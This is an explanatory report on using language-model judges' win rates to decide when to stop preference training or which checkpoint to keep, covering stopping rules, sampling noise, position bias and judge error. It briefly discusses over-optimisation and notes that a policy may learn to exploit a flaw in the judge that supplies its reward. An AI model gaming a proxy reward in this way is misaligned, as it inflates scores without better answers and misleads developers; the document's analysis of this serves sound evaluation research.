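# Using AI-judged win rates to decide when to stop alignment training

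## How win rates are measured and used to stop training

In preference training, developers train an already fluent language model to give the kinds of answer that people prefer. It normally follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. Preference training has no natural end point. Developers can pass over the data once or many times, the model changes with every step, and the last version is often not the best. Many teams therefore have a second language model compare each version's answers with those of some other model, and use the result to decide when to stop the run or which version to pick.

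The older family of methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which answer $y_1$ to prompt $x$ beats answer $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $r$ is a hidden quality score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the model to increase its expected reward minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from the starting model's. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains directly on the preferred and rejected answers. Its classification loss uses the same $\beta$ to limit how far the model moves,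 and a smaller $\beta$ allows more movement.

The model being trained is called the policy, and a checkpoint is a copy of it saved at one point in the run.

### From single verdicts to a win rate

A judge is a model that takes a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. It can be a reward model, which scores each answer separately, and the higher score wins, or a general chat model with written instructions. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of DPO on freshly generated answers, uses three open reward models and OpenAI's GPT-5 family with a fixed prompt. Its GPT judges must return 0 or 1 to indicate the winning answer, so they cannot record a tie. Other judge prompts allow ties. In *UPA* (2026), a system for improving prompts automatically, the judge chooses among five verdicts that range from "much better" for one answer, through a tie, to "much better" for the other.

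The model on the other side of the comparison is the reference. Suppose the checkpoint and the reference each answer the same $n$ prompts. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the judge prefers the checkpoint's answer to prompt $i$, 0 if it prefers the reference's, and ½ for a tie. The measured win rate is then

$$\hat{w} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{n}.$$

Language-model judges tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, often the first. Asking twice, with the order swapped, corrects for this. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders and counted a disagreement between the two verdicts as a tie. For a judge that must pick a winner, this is the same as averaging the two scores, so a judge that always picks the first answer gives a win rate of exactly 50%. If the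 judge may also declare ties, the two methods can give different results, because a win in one order and a tie in the other averages to ¾ but counts as ½ under the disagreement rule. Shuffling the order at random and asking once needs half as many judgements, but the bias then cancels only on average and adds some noise to each measurement.

How a team counts ties can change whether a model passes a win-rate threshold. Yuan and colleagues trained a series of models, each from the last, and reported that the second beat the first on 55.5% of prompts, lost on 11.7% and tied on 32.8%. The win rate is 55.5% if ties count as losses, 71.9% if they count as half a win, and 82.6% if they are excluded. Only the first of these figures would fall below a 60% threshold.

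A win rate measured on a finite set of prompts is an estimate of the judge's long-run win rate, which is the rate the same judge would give over unlimited prompts and repeated judgments. The estimate differs from the long-run rate by chance. The human win rate is the rate that the people whose preferences matter would give, and training can widen the gap between it and the judge's long-run rate.

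### What the reference does to the number

A win rate is always a win rate against something, and 50% means something different for each choice of reference.

When the reference is the starting model, a 50% win rate means preference training has gained nothing. This reference suits a developer who wants to know whether the run was worth doing, but it is less useful late in a successful run. Once the policy wins on nearly every prompt, further improvement can change few verdicts, so good checkpoints have similar win rates near 100%.

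Measuring win rates against a fixed outside model gives different runs and teams a shared baseline. Whether a model passes 50% may then have no bearing on whether training works. The three successive models of Yuan and colleagues had win rates of 9.94%, 15.38% and 20.44% against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as judge. Each model clearly improved on the one before, though all three lost most of their comparisons. The baseline can also be written text, and in summarization experiments it is often the human summary that came with the dataset.

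When each checkpoint is compared with the previous one, the reference moves, and a 50% win rate means no change since the last save. The comparison is sensitive to small recent differences because the two models are close in quality. But the individual win rates don't show how much the model has changed over the whole run. Suppose each of twenty successive checkpoints has a long-run win rate of 49% against the one before it. On a few hundred prompts, no single comparison would reveal a fall that small. If the Bradley–Terry model holds between checkpoints, the log-odds add, and the twentieth checkpoint beats the starting model only about 31% of the time.

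The Bradley–Terry model may also fail to hold. Suppose a judge compares a starting model A and two successive checkpoints, B and C, on three prompts. It ranks them C, B, A on the first prompt, B, A, C on the second, and A, C, B on the third. B beats A on two of the three prompts, and C beats B on two, but A also beats C on two. Each checkpoint beats the previous model by a wide margin, yet the final checkpoint loses to the starting model. This happens even though the judge is consistent on each prompt. Real judges add further inconsistencies, and *TrustJudge* (2025) measures how often their pairwise verdicts on small groups of answers fail to fit any single ranking.

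### Four stopping rules

A look is any occasion when a developer takes a reading that may trigger a decision. A stopping rule determines, from the readings so far, whether to continue, stop or keep a particular checkpoint. Four rules cover most practice.

One rule is to keep the checkpoint with the highest win rate. The developer trains for a planned number of steps, saves a checkpoint at each evaluation point, and measures each checkpoint's win rate against a fixed reference. Because the run never stops early, the win rates can be measured after training ends. The rule needs a way to break exact ties.

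Under the "stop after k declines" rule, the developer records the best win rate so far and keeps a counter. A new best resets the counter to zero, and any other reading adds one. When the counter reaches k, which engineers call the patience, training stops and the developer returns to the best checkpoint. A literal version of the rule counts only consecutive falls from one reading to the next, so a run that zigzags below its best never triggers it.

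Under a threshold rule, the developer sets a target win rate in advance, such as 60% against the starting model, and stops training at the first measurement that reaches it. A run may never reach the target, so the rule also needs a maximum training length.

At each evaluation, the developer measures the new checkpoint's win rate against the previous checkpoint. If it is above 50%, training continues. Otherwise, the developer stops training and keeps the previous checkpoint.

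An invented run of eight looks shows how far these can disagree.

| Look | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading against the starting model (%) | 54 | 59 | 57 | 62 | 61 | 60 | 63 | 58 |
| Reading against the previous checkpoint (%) | 54 | 56 | 48 | 55 | 49 | 49 | 53 | 45 |

A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest win rate selects checkpoint 7. With a patience of two, training stops at look 6 and the developer goes back to checkpoint 4. With a patience of three, training continues past the dip and the developer selects checkpoint 7. A 60% threshold ends the run at look 4, and a 55% threshold ends it at look 2. The comparison with the previous checkpoint fails at look 3, so the developer keeps checkpoint 2. The table doesn't show which of these choices is right, because several of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

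Learning rate schedules complicate all four. Most runs lower the learning rate on a schedule fixed at the start, so a checkpoint at step 400 of a longer run has been trained at different learning rates from the final checkpoint of a run planned for 400 steps. The two models can therefore differ.

### The rules in use

Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University gave the clearest early description of a judged stopping procedure. They started from Llama 2 70B, had the model write several answers to new prompts and grade them itself, and trained it by DPO on pairs of its highest-graded and lowest-graded answers. They saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and used Anthropic's Claude 2 to compare each checkpoint's answers with those of the previous one on 253 validation prompts. This is, or is close to, the rule of continuing training while each new checkpoint beats the last. They give no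 margin by which a checkpoint had to win in their account of the training details. On 253 prompts, changing one verdict from loss to win raises the win rate by 0.4 percentage points.

In the project, the policy's own grades supplied the training pairs, Claude 2 guided when to stop training, and GPT-4 scored the published comparisons on 256 other prompts. Using a separate judge for each task is a strength of the design because a quirk of Claude 2 that made training stop at the wrong point would not automatically inflate the published result too.

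Off-the-shelf software has made this kind of monitoring easy. TRL, an open-source library for preference training from the company Hugging Face, has 3 million downloads a month, according to the company's *TRL v1.0* announcement of March 2026. Hugging Face's *WinRateCallback* documentation describes code that generates answers to the evaluation prompts at every evaluation step. A judge compares them with answers from the trainer's reference model, or from the initial model if there is no reference model, and the callback logs the result as a single number. The answer order is shuffled by default, and an optional "soft" judge returns a probability of winning instead of just picking a winner. The callback only logs the number, so users have to supply any rule for acting on it.

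The usage example in the same documentation already imported the callback from TRL's experimental section, and by September 2026 Hugging Face's *Callbacks* page no longer listed it. The page does list a callback for the logging service Weave that accepts custom scoring functions. Those functions take one prompt and one answer, so they suit a reward model's score better than a comparison of two answers.

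Recent papers often choose among dozens of checkpoints by a score, but that score is not always a win rate. *PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to grasp implied meanings with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt with one another. It saved a checkpoint at every optimizer step and kept the one that scored highest on a held-out set of up to 600 questions. A language model judged whether each answer matched a reference answer, and the answer counted as correct if the judge's probability of "yes" exceeded that of "no" by more than 0.8. The score is therefore an accuracy, since the judge did not compare pairs of answers. The same judge supplied the training reward, so a flaw in the judge that the policy had learned to exploit would raise both the reward and the selection score. The judge agreed with two authors' hand labels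 on 80 of 100 examples.

*InfoMem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to read long documents in pieces, scored it every two steps over 120 steps, and kept the checkpoint, out of about 60, with the highest accuracy on 128 validation examples. That accuracy seems to come from matching the answer's text against the correct one, as the training reward did, rather than from a language model judge. The paper also used a language model as judge, but only for two of the final benchmarks.

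When checkpoints tied on accuracy, Park and colleagues chose the later one, reasoning that it had absorbed more of the training signal, while Han and colleagues chose the earlier one, hoping it would generalize better. With 128 examples, accuracy can take only 129 values, so ties among 60 checkpoints are likely and the tie-breaking rule matters. The earlier checkpoint is safer if the run has passed its peak, and the later one is safer if the run is still improving.

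*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) also tests a patience rule, along with other stopping rules, on six runs of 15 rounds each in which a model trains on its own output. The patience rule, called "validation stopping", returns the best checkpoint once held-out accuracy has gone two rounds without improvement. The paper also includes an "oracle" that picks the checkpoint with the best test score. Developers could not use the oracle in practice, but its score is the highest that any stopping rule could reach.

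### Why anyone stops early

The reason to stop a run early is to avoid over-optimisation, which is training past the point where a rising proxy score still means better answers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, showed that DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, over-optimise even though none of them has a separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, at seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

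Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. In the largest models, most runs with loose KL limits reached their best win rate within the first quarter of an epoch (one pass over the data) and then got worse, so stopping early would have produced a better model than completing even one epoch. IPO was less prone to this decline and showed little or none at 6.9 billion parameters. Each run's curve is based on only a few checkpoints, so the timing of the peak is approximate.

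Rafailov and colleagues also fitted a formula to the rise and fall. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they used

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $R$ stands for the win rate and $a$ and $b$ are constants to fit. Leo Gao and colleagues had proposed this form earlier for RLHF. For positive $b$ it has a single peak, and setting the derivative to zero puts that peak at $d^{*} = e^{a/b-1}$. In principle one could fit the curve to early checkpoints and predict where to stop. In practice the readings near the start say little about $b$, the constant that bends the curve down, until the bend has begun.

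Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that early stopping cannot fix runs that peak early and then decline. They say this is because developers cannot monitor the win rate during training, and choosing checkpoints by evaluation loss, which developers can monitor, yields poor ones. This is part of their argument for a new method, PEPO, which trains several small DPO models on separate parts of the data and favours answers on which the models agree.

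The second reason is well supported. In their own DPO runs, the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss did not have the highest win rate, and higher losses were associated with better win rates. Rafailov and colleagues had found no useful relation between a checkpoint's loss and its win rate within a given model size. The same mismatch occurs in supervised fine-tuning. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), on training agents from demonstrations, reports that in 10 of 11 runs the validation loss was lowest after the first epoch, while the checkpoint that solved the most development tasks always came from the third epoch or later. Loss measures how well the model predicts someone else's text, but the developer cares about the text the model writes.

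The first reason is much weaker. Barla and colleagues plot the win rates of DPO and PEPO against the initial model after each epoch, and this plot is their main evidence that DPO's win rate rises and then falls. When they compare PEPO with two rival methods, they report each method at its best epoch. Yuan and colleagues had monitored a win rate during training more than two years earlier. *GOPO* (2026) plots GPT-5's judgments throughout a run, comparing the policy at each point with a rival method's policy at the same training step. A win rate is more expensive to measure than a loss, because the policy must generate full answers and the judge costs money. But the reference answers can be stored, so each check needs only $n$ new answers and at most $2n$ judgments, which cost little compared with most training runs.

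A stronger objection is that Barla and colleagues plot scores on the same benchmark they use to report results, and a method that uses its test prompts to decide when to stop has no clean test left. A developer who wants to stop by win rate needs a separate set of prompts and a trustworthy judge, and has to deal with noisy readings. These difficulties make the method harder to do well, but they don't rule it out. The results in both papers also support looking at each run separately. The DPO runs in the PEPO experiments improved for the first few epochs before dropping, while many of the earlier summarization runs peaked within a fraction of an epoch, so no single rule about the number of epochs would have worked for both.

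### Three questions a rule may answer

The best checkpoint and the right time to stop are different things, though people speak of them as one. Let $w_t$ be the judge's long-run win rate for checkpoint $t$ against a fixed reference. A stopping rule may be meant to answer any of three questions.

1. Is this checkpoint better than the reference? That is, does $w_t$ exceed ½?
2. Which checkpoint is best? That is, which saved $t$ has the largest $w_t$?
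3. Has the run passed its peak? That is, would every later checkpoint fall short of the best one so far?

Knowing that a model beats its reference tells you little about whether its win rate has peaked, and vice versa. A run whose long-run win rates go 54%, 66%, 58% has passed its peak by the last checkpoint but still beats the reference comfortably. A run measured against a much stronger outside model may peak at 20% without ever beating it. The threshold rule tests whether the model beats the reference if the threshold is 50%, or whether it does so by a set margin if the threshold is higher. It doesn't show how much the model would improve with further training.

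One way to choose which checkpoint to keep is to take the one with the highest win rate. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats this choice as a separate problem from early stopping, in which limited validation data must be used to pick a checkpoint after the run has finished. Its baseline is to keep the last one. Any selection rule also needs a definition of "best". *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) selects a checkpoint that scores well and still has varied rewards, rather than the one with the highest average reward, because a policy that has collapsed into a narrow set of answers can score highest. In *RecurSE* (2026), where the model being trained is itself a judge, selecting by validation accuracy alone led to a late, over-optimised checkpoint 5.41 points worse than the best available.

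Whether the run has peaked is the hardest question to answer, because it depends on checkpoints that do not exist yet. The patience rule and the comparison with the previous checkpoint both assume that a run that has stopped improving lately will not improve again. In the invented run above, both would have stopped training before the highest reading. The question is easier in one respect, because the judge only has to put the checkpoints in the right order, even if its win rates are wrong.

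Some evidence on whether AI judges can identify when quality peaks comes from outside model training. *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025) followed an AI system that revised its advice to rice growers in Japan over several rounds, and compared the round at which human experts' scores peaked with the round that language-model judges picked. The best judge came within one round of the experts' peak on 87.5% of the score series. The worst judge, which was the model that had written the advice, did so on 12.5%. The panel's average came within one round on every series.

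## How much one win rate can vary by chance

The win rates of neighbouring checkpoints in the invented run above differed by one to five points. With a few hundred prompts, chance alone can produce gaps that large. Using different prompts, generating the answers again or repeating the judging would each have given different win rates.

### Three sources of noise

Suppose a developer uses $n$ prompts, samples $m$ answers to each one, and asks the judge $r$ times about each pair of answers. Let $s_{ijk}$ be the score (1, ½ or 0) of the $k$-th verdict on the $j$-th pair of answers to prompt $i$. It has four parts:

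$$s_{ijk} = w + P_i + A_{ij} + J_{ijk}.$$

Here $w$ is the judge's long-run win rate. $P_i$ is the amount by which prompt $i$ suits the checkpoint better or worse than the average prompt, $A_{ij}$ is the luck of the particular answers, and $J_{ijk}$ is the luck of the particular verdict. If the prompts are independent draws from a large pool, the last three parts are uncorrelated and average zero, and the variance of the reading is

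$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat w) = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{nm} + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{nmr}.$$

Judging the same answers again reduces only the last term. Sampling new answers reduces the last two, and adding prompts reduces all three. A developer with a fixed number of judgments therefore gets the most precise estimate by using as many prompts as possible, with one answer and one judgment for each. Collecting more answers or judgments per prompt is useful when suitable prompts run out.

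*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) derived a formula of this kind for judges that give scores, and measured its terms. Five models each answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, ten times, and the same five models scored every answer from 1 to 10. Prompt variance ranged from 0.39 to 1.53 across the models, and answer variance from 0 to 0.27. The remainder, between 0.56 and 1.49, combined judging noise with each judge's consistent biases on particular questions, and asking the same judge again would remove only the noise. On MindEval, a set of simulated therapy sessions, prompt variance was much lower, and one model's answer variance was about three times its prompt variance. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), generating new answers produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as re-running the judges on old ones, though with only three answers per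 model.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, worked through a case in which a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. A third of the variance then comes from differences between questions and two thirds from sampling the answers. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

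Miller advises against removing the sampling noise by setting the policy's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. In his example, every probability would become 0 or 1, and the variance between questions would rise from 1/12 to 1/4, equal to the total variance before. The win rate would also come from a model that behaves differently from the one people will use.

Zhu and colleagues' formula also has a term for the choice of judge, because some judges are consistently more lenient than others. Adding prompts doesn't shrink this term, which made up over 94% of the variance in their benchmark scores when each question had one answer and one judge. If the judge stays the same throughout a training run, a constant offset of this kind cancels when the developer compares checkpoints, but not when they compare a checkpoint with a fixed threshold. Messing (2026), in *Hidden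 Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary 95% intervals covered the target less often as $n$ grew. These intervals ignore the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions, so adding prompts narrows them around one judge's opinion.

### The standard error of one reading

The simplest case has one answer and one judgment per prompt, and no ties. Each verdict is then a win with probability $w$, and the standard error of the reading is

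$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat w) = \sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}.$$

Yuan and colleagues used 253 prompts to monitor training. For a win rate near 50%, the standard error with that many prompts is $0.5/\sqrt{253}$, or about 3.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 6.2 points either way, so a reading of 55% is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from 49% to 61%. Reducing the standard error to 2 points requires 625 prompts, and reducing it to 1 point requires 2,500, since halving the error requires four times as many prompts.

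This formula already includes the noise from prompts, answers and judgments. When every verdict is either a win or a loss, those three variances add up to $w(1-w)$ whatever their relative sizes, so the formula needs no extra term for judge noise.

Ties make a measured win rate more precise. If the judge declares a tie on a share $t$ of prompts, the variance of one score falls from $w(1-w)$ to $w(1-w) - t/4$. For Yuan and colleagues' win rate of 71.9%, with 32.8% ties, the standard error on 256 prompts is 2.2 points, compared with 2.8 under the formula without ties.

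Related prompts make the win rate less precise, because ten versions of one request carry less information than ten separate requests. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from whole groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this made the standard error three times as large. Several answers to the same prompt are also related, so a developer should average their results for each prompt before calculating the standard error, instead of treating all $nm$ answers as independent.

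*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a stopping rule that is subject to both problems. The rule keeps Yuan and colleagues' schedule and number of prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and adds a second version of each prompt with a length limit. Training stops if the average of the two win rates falls. The second set helps less than 253 new prompts would, because it repeats the same requests. The rule also has no margin for noise. If the average has the same long-run value at two successive checkpoints, the second reading will be lower about half the time, however many prompts are used.

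### Two checkpoints on the same prompts

A developer choosing between checkpoints cares about the difference between two readings. Let $s^A_i$ and $s^B_i$ be the scores of checkpoints A and B on prompt $i$, both against the same reference. The difference between the readings is the average of $s^A_i - s^B_i$, so its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat w_A - \hat w_B) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s^A) + \mathrm{Var}(s^B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s^A, s^B)}{n}.$$

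The covariance is zero if the two checkpoints are tested on separate sets of prompts, but usually positive if they share prompts, because both tend to win on prompts where the reference did badly. If both scores have variance $v$ and correlation $\rho$, the expression becomes $2v(1-\rho)/n$. For win rates near 50% without ties, this gives the following standard errors, in percentage points.

| Prompts | One reading | Difference, $\rho = 0$ | Difference, $\rho = 0.5$ | Difference, $\rho = 0.8$ |
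|---|---|---|---|---|
| 253 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 625 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Pairing requires only that the developer keep the individual verdicts. For win-or-loss verdicts, the variance of the difference in win rates is the share of prompts on which the two checkpoints got different results, minus the square of the difference, all divided by $n$. If the results differ on 30% of 253 prompts and the win rates are close, the standard error is 3.4 points.

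Judging the two checkpoints directly against each other on 253 prompts gives a win rate with a standard error of 3.1 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if both checkpoints are close to the reference in quality, the expected difference between this win rate and 50% is about the same as the expected difference between their win rates against the reference. A direct comparison is therefore about as sensitive as a paired comparison of those two win rates with a correlation of 0.5.

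The correlation between two checkpoints' results is limited because they share the prompts and any stored reference answers, but the randomness in their answers and verdicts is independent. In Miller's example, only a third of the variance comes from the questions, so even two identical checkpoints would have a correlation of just one third, and the standard error of their difference on 253 prompts would be 3.6 points. All of that error comes from randomness in the answers and verdicts, so five answers per prompt would reduce it to 1.6 points, exactly as five times as many prompts would. New prompts are much more useful than new answers for measuring one checkpoint's win rate, but the two are almost equally useful for comparing very similar checkpoints.

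Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separated the noise from the choice of questions ("data noise") from the noise from sampling different answers ("prediction noise") for more than 100,000 pairs of models. Prediction noise was usually larger in paired comparisons. On the mathematics test MATH500, the data standard error was typically less than half the prediction standard error. The variance of a paired difference was close to the variance of one model's score, as the formula gives for a correlation of 0.5.

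One of Wang's examples resembles checkpoint selection. He compared the scores of two training runs, started from the same model, on 500 software tasks. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. With pairing, the gap was 1.7 standard errors, and it rose to 3.5 when he also averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints. The averaging needs no new evaluations, since the results already exist, but it measures performance over a stretch of training and can hide a brief peak.

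Wang also warns against judging noise by how much a training curve wobbles. Every point on the curve uses the same questions, so the wobble contains no data noise, and even a smooth curve may sit several points from its long-run value. He measured only tests with right and wrong answers. Judged win rates add noise from the judge, and nobody has shown that the balance between types of noise is the same for them.

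### When the judge repeats itself

Several studies have isolated judging noise by giving a judge the same answers many times. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used 29 tasks, each with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, chosen to be close in quality. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judged each pair 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict for their task. This rate varied widely between tasks. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but the worst task reached 56%, which was possible because the judges could also declare a tie. At temperature 0, with ten repeats, the judges' average rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between repeats, so some of the changes in verdict may be due to position.

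Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, kept the order of the answers fixed. In a pilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two smaller Gemini models' answers to 50 prompts, judging each pair ten times at temperature 0. Its flip rate was 6.4%, and on 80% of the prompts it gave the same verdict all ten times. The same model won overall in every run. Ayyagari then tested ten models and four judges on full benchmarks, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had flip rates of about 5%. The other judges' flip rates ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

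The two papers define a flip differently. Yagubyan counts verdicts that disagree with the majority, and Ayyagari counts pairs of runs that disagree with each other. If one run in ten disagrees with the rest, the flip rate is 10% by Yagubyan's definition and 20% by Ayyagari's. Yagubyan's 13.6% and Ayyagari's 6.4% would therefore be further apart if both papers used the same definition.

Ayyagari's flip rate can be converted into a variance. If a judge picks the checkpoint with probability $p$ on some prompt, two runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the variance of one verdict. A flip rate of 5% therefore corresponds to a judgment variance of about 0.025, a tenth of the total variance of 0.25 for a win rate near 50%. On 253 prompts, re-running this judge would move the win rate by about one point. Removing the judge's noise would lower the full standard error only from 3.1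 to 3.0 points.

Individual verdicts can flip while the average stays about the same, because flips that help the checkpoint mostly cancel those that hurt it. Yagubyan calculates that a 100-question benchmark would contain about 14 unstable outcomes per run and argues that this could reverse gaps of up to 10 points. But 14 flips move the score by 14 points only if they all go the same way. If they are independent, a flip rate of 13.6% gives a standard deviation of at most 3.4 points on 100 questions. A 10-point gap between two separately judged models would then be about two standard deviations of judging noise, so a reversal is possible but unlikely.

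The cancellation does not keep the ranking stable when two models are nearly equal. In Ayyagari's larger experiment, two Llama models had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% against a fixed reference on 805 prompts, and they swapped places in 4 of 10 re-runs. At the average flip rate for that benchmark, judging noise alone gives the difference a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so a gap of 0.3 points should reverse in a little over a third of re-runs. Neighbouring checkpoints late in a run are often this close. Re-running the judge many times would show which checkpoint it prefers on those 805 prompts, but not which it would prefer on new ones. When Ayyagari separated judging noise from the noise caused by the limited set of prompts, the prompts accounted for most of the uncertainty about neighbouring ranks, and a perfectly repeatable judge would have left almost as many ranks unresolved.

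Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that inconsistent verdicts are often harmless because they occur where the answers are close. They had six small judges compare texts that people had already rated, showing each pair in both orders. On school reading passages, GPT-5.4-mini chose the same text both times for 66% of pairs in the quarter with the closest ratings and 96% in the quarter with the furthest apart. Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on far pairs was associated with accurate overall rankings, but consistency on close pairs had little connection to them. This is reassuring for a developer who compares a checkpoint with a much weaker starting model, but less so for one who compares each checkpoint with the previous one, because then nearly every pair is close. Brocai and Becker say that close pairs matter more when the models perform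 similarly.

### Position effects and forced choices

Averaging over many prompts reduces the effect of random flips, but it does not remove the effect of a preference for one position if the checkpoint's answer always appears there. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles, after forcing the summaries to similar lengths. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order changed the preferred summary in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article to the other end of the prompt could switch a judge's preference from the first summary to the second.

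Rates for other judges vary widely. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports contradictory preferences after the answers were swapped in 78.7% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini on one dataset and 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's share of wins departed from 50% for 21 judges. The gap ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. Position can still affect a judge with a small gap, because choices that favor the first answer can cancel out those that favor the second. In one of Zarei and colleagues' layouts, position decided almost a quarter of the pairs for GPT-OSS-120b, which chose the first summary both times in 11.3% of pairs and the second both times in 12.3%.

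A simple model shows what swapping the order can repair. Suppose the judge picks the first answer on a share $b$ of prompts regardless of quality, and on the rest prefers the checkpoint at a rate $v$. The reading is $b + (1-b)v$ with the checkpoint first, and $(1-b)v$ with it second. The average is

$$\tfrac12 + (1-b)\left(v - \tfrac12\right).$$

With $b = 0.4$ and $v = 60\%$, the checkpoint's win rate is 76% when its response is shown first and 36% when it is shown second. Averaging the two orders gives 56%. This removes the advantage of going first, but the prompts decided by position count as ties and pull the average towards 50%.

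In this example, the standard error on 253 prompts is 2.4 points if the developer has each pair of answers judged in both orders, and 3.1 if each pair is judged once in a random order. Using the extra judgments on 253 new prompts instead, also in random order, would give a standard error of 2.2. For win rates near 50%, judging both orders gives a smaller standard error than doubling the prompts only when position decides the verdict on more than half of the prompts. But new prompts also need new answers from the policy, so judging both orders often takes less compute.

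In Zarei and colleagues' experiments, letting the judge declare a tie often failed to stop it from choosing a summary by its position. When the prompt simply asked for the better summary, adding an "Equal" option increased disagreement between the two orders in six of eight settings, largely because judges declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never chose "Equal", yet with one layout its disagreement rose from 53% to 70% when the option was available. The option worked better when the judge assessed one criterion at a time and wrote an analysis before choosing. Together, the analysis and the option cut disagreement by 44% to 65%. But the judges then chose the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and most of the others were ties. A win rate from such a judge is more stable but may barely change as the policy improves. The study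 used no human ratings, so it cannot show whether the ties were right.

Some evidence suggests that forced choices carry real information. Yagubyan doubts them because his judges often picked winners between answers whose separate scores differed by only a few tenths of a point out of 10. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared separate scoring with direct comparison on 7,000 pairs of answers with reference labels for quality. GPT-5's separate scores tied on 59.8% of pairs, while its direct comparisons tied on only 3.9%. On pairs where the scores tied but the labels differed, the direct comparison nearly always picked a winner, and was right 78.5% of the time. At least for this judge, many ties came from a coarse scoring scale, and forcing a choice recovered quality differences that the scores missed.

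### How judge errors shrink real differences

Random errors do not leave the expected win rate alone. Let $W$ be the human win rate, and suppose the judge agrees with people's preference with probability $a$, whichever side they prefer. It reports a win on a share $aW$ of prompts by being right and on a share $(1-a)(1-W)$ by being wrong. Adding these gives

$$w = aW + (1-a)(1-W) = \tfrac12 + (2a-1)\left(W - \tfrac12\right).$$

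A judge that is right 75% of the time halves every win rate's distance from 50%, so a true win rate of 56% appears as 53% on average. A checkpoint needs a human win rate of 70% for its expected judged win rate to reach a 60% threshold. The checkpoints keep the same expected order, because a higher $W$ still gives a higher $w$ whenever $a$ is above one half. But the gaps between them shrink, while the standard error does not. With a perfect judge, about 280 prompts are enough to put a true 56% two standard errors above 50%, but this judge needs about 1,100.

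A developer who knows $a$ can reverse the formula, but this amplifies the noise along with the signal. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains that the variance grows by a factor of $1/J^2$, where $J$ is the judge's accuracy on true wins plus its accuracy on true losses, minus one. If both accuracies equal $a$, $J$ is $2a-1$. At $a = 0.75$, the corrected win rate from 253 prompts has a standard error of 6.3 points, even if the developer knows $a$ exactly.

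Asking the judge several times and averaging doesn't remove the shrinkage either. If errors were independent, a majority vote would help, since the majority of three votes, each 75% accurate, would be right 84% of the time. But most errors seem to repeat. In Ayyagari's main experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once in ten runs on only 12.5% of one benchmark's comparisons. If such a judge disagreed with people on a quarter of prompts, it would have to make at least half of those errors in every run.

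A real judge's accuracy also depends on the answers being compared. In Landesberg's experiment, accuracy rose from 66% on pairs with a small quality gap to 94% on pairs with a large one. At 66% accuracy, a true win rate of 56% would be measured as just under 52%. This shrinkage toward 50% is therefore likely to be worst for checkpoints that are close to the reference in quality.

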